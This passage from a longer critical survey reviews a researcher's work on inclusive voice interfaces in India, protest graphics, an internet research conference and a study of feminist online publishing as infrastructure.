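Some of this advice reflects the technology of the time. Assistants built on large language models generate their own replies, so designers no longer have to write out every conversation path. But these assistants still have to infer what the speaker meant, and their replies can vary, so it is still sensible for an app to repeat the amount and the recipient before it pays a bill.

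### Indian languages

Companies had realised that they needed Indian languages to reach new customers, but Kore said that the main languages for voice interfaces in India were American, British and Indian English, and French. He explained that there was too little data to train accurate models for India's regional languages. The brief has no usage figures to support this surprising list.

The companies found partial solutions. Before adding a region's language, Niki's researchers learned how people there talked about a particular task, and found that everyday wording worked better than literary translations. Navana Tech had difficulty turning speech into text because people mixed Hindi and English. It relied on icons and recorded audio, which Nanavati considered almost essential until synthetic speech sounded more natural.

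Common Voice tried to fill the gap in the data. It began in English, but tests in Taipei showed that people with other first languages wanted to contribute too. The team built a process that let people contribute in the language they preferred, rather than adding an arbitrary set of languages. This is a good way to find willing speakers, but it favours languages whose speakers are already online and organised. The team saw that it also needed recordings from a wider range of genders, accents and dialects.

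### Why disabled users came second

Naidu distinguishes access, which means including people of all kinds, from accessibility, which concerns people with disabilities. The companies paid more attention to access. They were competing for the "next billion users", many of whom lived in smaller towns and villages and had little experience of technology, and they saw voice mainly as a way to reach customers who could not read well.

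That aim affected the products. A picture of a light bulb beside a spoken prompt about the electricity bill helps someone who can see but can't read. A blind person needs an app that works by sound alone, and the products from Navana Tech and Slang Labs did not work that way. Slang Labs did mention that less tapping could help people with tremors.

Sheokand worked on a voice-based scribe for people with visual impairments. Her team spoke to potential users before writing the research questionnaire, and later tested the scribe by having people with visual impairments take examinations with it. She said the design process resembled that for other voice products, but the research was more detailed. She had not come across other work that used voice interfaces for accessibility.

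Naidu makes recommendations for several groups, drawing largely on the voice designer Cathy Pearl:

| Users | What the voice interface should offer |
|---|---|
| People with visual impairments | Brief exchanges that they can interrupt, and control over the speed of speech |
| People with cognitive disabilities | A simple sequence with enough context, and important information at the beginning or end |
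| People with hearing impairments | Volume control, transcripts or a link to hearing devices, and alternatives to speech |
| People with physical disabilities | Recognition of broken or varying speech, and suitable pauses while the device listens |
| People with non-normative speech | Text-to-speech alternatives |

She also points to older services that reached people with far simpler technology. Avaaj Otalo, developed in 2008, gave farmers agricultural information by phone. Its designers worked with existing radio programmes and switched to explicit instructions because these caused less confusion. Mobile Vaani lets people in rural areas call a number to leave a message about their community or hear other people's messages. Both are deterministic, so they avoid the training problems of AI products, and a company might reach people with little schooling better through a phone line like these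 than through a voice assistant.

### Privacy and the microphone

Many voice devices listen constantly for a wake word such as "Okay Google". Most companies say they send recordings to their servers only after someone says the wake word. Naidu notes that questions remain about how long a device keeps the surplus data and how well it protects that data. In 2019 the press reported that Apple was sharing some Siri recordings with contractors for quality control. Apple then let people choose whether to share theirs.

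A device's architecture can affect privacy more than its settings do. One interviewee said that Google's Pixel devices processed speech on the device and uploaded nothing to the cloud. Google had done this for speed, and users' privacy was a side effect. A company could drop such a design if cloud processing became faster.

The interviews also cover privacy notices, the subject of Naidu's 2018 essay. Long notices are already hard to follow on a screen, and Sheokand thought they would be difficult to communicate by voice. She wanted people to be able to read the text, but some devices have no screen. With spoken consent, background noise or poor audio can make it unclear what someone agreed to.

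India's new requirements for plain notices in many languages will make this problem more pressing from May 2027. The maker of a speaker without a screen could perhaps send the notice to the owner's phone, but that wouldn't reach a visitor whose voice the speaker also picks up.

Naidu recommends that companies leave voice features off until people choose to turn them on, and that devices have a hard "off" switch. Both measures are simple and would help almost everyone. She also wants prominent visual signals when a device is recording, and one interviewee suggested an equivalent of the light beside a webcam. A blind person couldn't see a light, so the device would also need a sound or vibration.

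Sheokand said that most voice companies did not consider privacy when they first planned a product, because they were still struggling to make it work. She proposed letting people opt out of having their data used for training, but accepted that this could make research data harder to find. CIS had asked about this conflict between privacy and access to research data at the start of the project. Common Voice eases it by asking for donations, telling contributors what the recordings are for and letting them take part without a profile. But people sound different reading sentences aloud for a research project than they do ordering dinner in a noisy kitchen, so donated recordings can't replace all the data companies collect from customers.

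### The future of voice design

The interviewees expected voice interfaces to spread but not to replace screens. Kore saw voice as one more way of interacting with devices. Sheokand predicted that, after some initial friction, its main users would be older people and others without digital skills. She also said that people who distrust online banking would be unable to use a voice interface for it. Her prediction therefore depends on companies earning the trust of older and less digitally skilled users.

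Branson worried that voice interfaces would all become alike, as screens had, and saw the universal use of wake words as an early sign. She hoped that open data would let other developers compete with the standard model. Naidu shares the concern and writes that design should break the "templatisation" of interfaces. But similarity also helps people who have learned one assistant to use another, which matters most for the inexperienced users these companies were trying to attract.

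Naidu's main conclusion is that designers should consider digital rights as well as usability. She argues that there was no clear evidence yet that voice products closed the gap in access for marginalised people, despite the claims made for them. This is a fair reading of the interviews, but confirming it would require a study of users. She also sees the lack of guidelines for inclusive voice design in India as a problem, but the brief does not supply a full set. It ends with questions, including what ethical guidelines designers should have and how they could learn about data protection.

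## Protest graphics and feminist content creation, 2022 onwards

Naidu's later projects deal with images and publications that people make for political reasons. They are a 2022 study of protest graphics and a 2024 study of feminist publishing online, which she wrote with Puthiya Purayil Sneha, a colleague from the voice interface project.

### Protest images on social media

Naidu lists the 2022 study in her portfolio as *Designing the Narratives of Protests*. Its subtitle describes the subject as the role of design in how protests appear on Indian social media. The entry lists no co-author, funder or publisher, and doesn't include which protests and images she examined, how she chose them or what she concluded about the designer's role. The subtitle suggests that she was interested in how design affects the way people who were not at a protest see it.

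Indian designers had recently produced a lot of material for such a study. In December 2019 the government introduced the Citizenship (Amendment) Act, which makes it easier for non-Muslim migrants from neighbouring Muslim-majority countries to become Indian citizens. Protests followed across the country. According to AIGA Eye on Design's *How Designers in India Turned Digital Tools Into Virtual Grounds of Activism*, protesters carried handmade posters and hand-lettered flyers, while designers, typographers and artists shared graphics through Instagram and Google Drive. It is unclear whether Naidu's study covered these protests.

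An Instagram post reaches followers on their phones, but a stranger can print a file from a shared folder and carry it in a march. If someone photographs the march and posts the picture, the graphic becomes part of how people elsewhere see the protest.

A close reading of such images can show what they emphasise, such as a crowd, a single face or a slogan. Finding out how viewers interpreted them, or whether anyone joined a march as a result, would require interviews with viewers or data on how the posts spread.

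### A conference about home

Protest was also a subject at the Internet Researchers' Conference, which Naidu helped to organise from 25 to 27 May 2022. CIS started the series in 2016 for people who study the internet in India. The 2022 conference was the fifth, and the first held online. Its theme was the home, where the pandemic had confined many people for much of the previous two years. The organisers noted that stay-at-home rules assumed the home was stable and safe. They invited sessions on home as a refuge, but also as a place of violence, care, work and political organising.

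In its conference programme, the Centre for Internet and Society (2022) lists Naidu as one of eight members of the conference team. The team also included Sneha, Shweta Mohandas and Pranav Manjesh Bidare, who had all worked on the voice interface project. The programme credits the team jointly, so Naidu's share of the work is unclear. Aparna Chivukula, not Naidu, designed the posters. The event had support from the Internet Society Foundation and a feminist research network of the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international group that campaigns on internet rights.

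Anushka Bhilwar was scheduled to speak about social media in the citizenship law protests and in later protests during the pandemic, and about how people could take part from home. A workshop covered movements that had shifted from public spaces into private ones. Anurag Mazumdar's talk, the closest to Naidu's work on interfaces, was about the "go home" feature in taxi apps such as Uber and Ola. The feature matches drivers with passengers heading towards a destination the driver has chosen, usually once or twice a day. Mazumdar found that drivers were enthusiastic about it because it gave them some control over work that an algorithm otherwise directed.

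### What "feminist infrastructure" means

Sneha and Naidu started their study of feminist publishing in the second half of 2018, and CIS published it on 25 March 2024. In a later book chapter, *Online Feminist Publishing and Content Creation as Feminist Infrastructure in India* (2026), they attribute the delay to the pandemic and "other institutional challenges". They shared the research and writing, and Naidu designed the report with Yatharth. Padmini Ray Murray of Design Beku reviewed it. The report does not name a funder.

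In *Understanding Feminist Infrastructures*, Sneha and Naidu (2024) treat the meaning of "feminist infrastructure" as an open question. They start from an APC article by Sophie Toupin and Alexandra Hache, who include participatory design, safe spaces and social solidarity as well as hardware and software. Toupin and Hache's examples include feminist servers, bots that counter trolls, and workshops where women and transgender people can learn to build technology. Sneha and Naidu also use the sociologist Susan Leigh Star's observation that infrastructure becomes visible when it breaks down. They argue that people similarly notice the lack of feminist infrastructure when they cannot use a space safely or at all.

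They explored the idea further in two workshops in Bengaluru in 2019. At the Unbox Festival, 20 participants from various professions suggested keywords, then split into four groups to draw their ideal infrastructure. One group drew a building under a large umbrella that caught a rain of sexism, trolls and patriarchy and filtered it into democracy, equality and matriarchy. Another put safety at the centre of a drawing that included street lights, public toilets, transport and citizens' groups. A third wrote a code of conduct to be enforced by a diverse panel, and the fourth drew a road map with stops for ramps and shared housework.

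The second workshop, held at a series of talks called Design Dialogues, was for creative practitioners and focused on free speech. Photographers, architects, designers and others proposed, for example, that platforms train moderators in feminist principles and that illustrators stop stereotyping women by profession.

The interviews widened the term again. Urvashi Butalia, who runs the feminist publishing house Zubaan, counted trade union protests and community libraries as part of feminist infrastructure. Others brought up office air conditioning, which commonly suits men better than women. These examples show that infrastructure is more than cables and servers, but a term this broad is of limited help to someone deciding what to build or fund first. The 2026 chapter defines feminist infrastructures more precisely, as inclusive, accessible, multimodal (using several media) and "developed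 with an ethics of care". That definition gives designers some criteria, but no guidance on how to weigh them against one another.

### The interviews

Sneha and Naidu conducted 12 interviews with founders, editors and contributors between 2018 and 2020. They list eight publications and platforms and three individuals, including Zubaan, Khabar Lahariya (a rural news organisation), Sexuality and Disability (a website for women with disabilities) and the illustrator Indu Harikumar. Some do not call themselves feminist, but all publish work on gender or sexuality.

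The researchers found interviewees by snowball sampling, in which each contact suggests others. This is a practical way to reach a small and wary community, but it tends to find people who already know one another. The study can therefore show what problems feminist publishers in India face and how those problems arise, but not how common they are. The researchers also interviewed no readers, so the evidence about what audiences want comes from the people trying to reach them.

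### How platforms shape the work

Most of the interviewees had started online because publishing there was cheap and could reach many people. Sexuality and Disability had little alternative, since few mainstream publications were open to the subject when it began. Khabar Lahariya started as a printed newspaper, with large type and hand-drawn illustrations for readers who were only partly literate. Distribution was difficult, so after a year of publishing both in print and online, it dropped the print edition. It trained its reporters to make videos on cheap phones.

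Pooja Pande, then a senior manager there, said that phones let rural women record and share their own material. She also thought rural publishers used technology more creatively than urban ones. But Sneha and Naidu point out that many rural women can't afford a phone or are not free to own one.

Cheap tools also limited what publications could look like. Feminism in India and the magazine In Plainspeak used ready-made website templates because they could not afford anything else. Feminism in India hired a designer and a developer for a new site only in 2022, after working to raise revenue. Paromita Vohra, the founder of Agents of Ishq, a project about sex and love, objected to templates because they remove complexity from design. Naidu's voice interface brief had similarly criticised "templatisation". Vohra's illustrators draw by hand or in a handmade style, avoiding the flat digital style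 common online. They follow a style sheet so that the bodies they show are diverse and gender-fluid.

Harikumar's illustrations are the most detailed example of a platform affecting an image. She invites people on Instagram to send her photographs of themselves and stories about sexuality, relationships and mental health, and uses both to draw them. The photographs let her include details such as body hair, which helps her avoid conventional figures. Instagram suits her because it is built around pictures and feels more intimate to her than Facebook.

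But a social media platform removed one of her drawings because it depicted an extramarital affair, although the drawing was not realistic. After the interview, she reduced the nudity in her work. She believes this protects it from removal and brings it a larger audience and more press coverage. Her experience shows how a platform can influence an artist beyond the posts it deletes. However, the study includes no figures from her social media account, so it doesn't establish whether the change increased her reach.

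Language was another constraint. Publishers complained that there were too few fonts for Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, and no suitable Hindi equivalents for many terms about gender and sexuality. In Plainspeak tried to publish at least one Hindi article a month, but most were translations from English. The writer Latha Pratibha Madhukar, who had published mainly in Hindi and Marathi, switched to English, which gave her better access to social media and digital tools.

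### Who gets heard, and who is safe

The internet also benefited some castes more than others. An anonymous Dalit writer, from the castes that Hindu society once treated as untouchable, said that more people listened to Dalit women online than offline. But she said readers were hesitant about Dalit feminist publications, which lacked the networks of mainstream ones. One project about Dalit women's struggles for justice needed another magazine's help to get its Twitter account verified. Genderlog, a Twitter account with a different guest curator each week, drew most of its curators and followers from dominant castes despite working with well-known Dalit feminists.

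The Dalit writer added that Dalit women had to be especially careful about what they said online, yet needed to stay on social media because they had so little visibility elsewhere. People who need a service have little power to refuse its conditions, whether that means consenting to data collection or, as here, putting up with abuse.

In an interview reported in Khabar Lahariya's *Building Feminist Digital Infrastructures in the Age of Gendered Disinformation*, Sneha named safety and sustainability as the two main challenges the study found. Several interviewees had been trolled, and some had faced pressure to censor themselves, including from relatives who feared for them. They took mostly simple precautions, such as publishing sensitive pieces anonymously, keeping addresses offline and ignoring people who only wanted to harass them. Harikumar sometimes turned off comments and left contributors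 untagged.

These methods are of little use to a reporter in a village, where everyone knows who she is. Pande said that Khabar Lahariya's reporters had faced intimidation in person, and that officials sometimes had to step in. An online safety tool would not have helped them, which supports her view that online and offline protection must work together.

Sneha and Naidu recommend comprehensive free speech laws and a clear legal definition of hate speech. They complain that platforms leave up obvious abuse while removing legitimate work, and they worry that officials or platforms could misuse vague rules. A clear definition might help with both problems, but its effect would depend on who applied it. The interviews provide good evidence that publishers need better protection, but much less evidence about which law would provide it. On that question, Sneha and Naidu rely mainly on other research.

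### Labour and money

Many of the publications were self-financed and managed by their founders, with small staffs whose members each did several jobs. Japleen Pasricha of Feminism in India said that an organisation had to maintain accounts on several social media platforms to use the digital space effectively. Each platform has its own formats to learn and comments to deal with, and readers see little of this work.

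Two of the eight publications and platforms had stopped by the time the study came out. The Ladies Finger, an online women's magazine, had been inactive since 2019 and Genderlog since 2020. Smashboard, an alternative social network for people fighting patriarchy, won an international innovation prize, but its founder Noopur Tiwari said investors considered it too ambitious. She also felt that selling feminism as a product undermined its purpose. Nisha Susan, co-founder of The Ladies Finger, wanted more women in leadership and fundraising.

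These accounts make a convincing case that money and staff are as much a part of a publication's infrastructure as its website. But Sneha and Naidu give no budgets, wages or working hours, so a funder could not use the study to estimate the cost of running such a publication. They also call for archives, since a publication's work can disappear when it closes, and for a set of feminist design principles. They suggest that these principles should support accessibility, multiple languages, and caste and gender diversity, but leave the full set to future work.

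### Independent research

The 2026 chapter reworks the study for scholars of the digital humanities, who use computing in subjects such as history and literature. It appears in *Critical Infrastructure Studies and Digital Humanities*, edited by Liu, Pawlicka-Deger and Smithies and published by the University of Minnesota Press. The chapter centres on an infographic, *Bridging Intersectional Gaps in Digital Infrastructures*, which uses 14 icons for themes such as access, inclusion and safety. The icons recur across six sections, from publishers' reasons for going online to what feminist infrastructures could look like, so readers can follow a theme throughout.

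The book's contributors also recorded the resources behind their chapters. In *Infrastructure Manifest*, Naidu lists the CIS office, a research intern, support staff, unpaid help from family and the labour of domestic workers, whose unfair pay and lack of benefits she calls an ethical concern. About 80% of the software and other tools she lists were proprietary, including Adobe Illustrator and InDesign. In her account of the 2018 open knowledge panel, she had urged designers to be more sensitive to open access, but like Pooja Saxena, she still relied on proprietary software.

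The book's list of authors, *Contributors* (2026), describes Naidu as an "independent researcher", her latest documented affiliation. It lists privacy, accessibility and digital identities among her research areas. Sneha has moved to the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad. Naidu's portfolio does not include the chapter or any talk or exhibition from 2025 or 2026.
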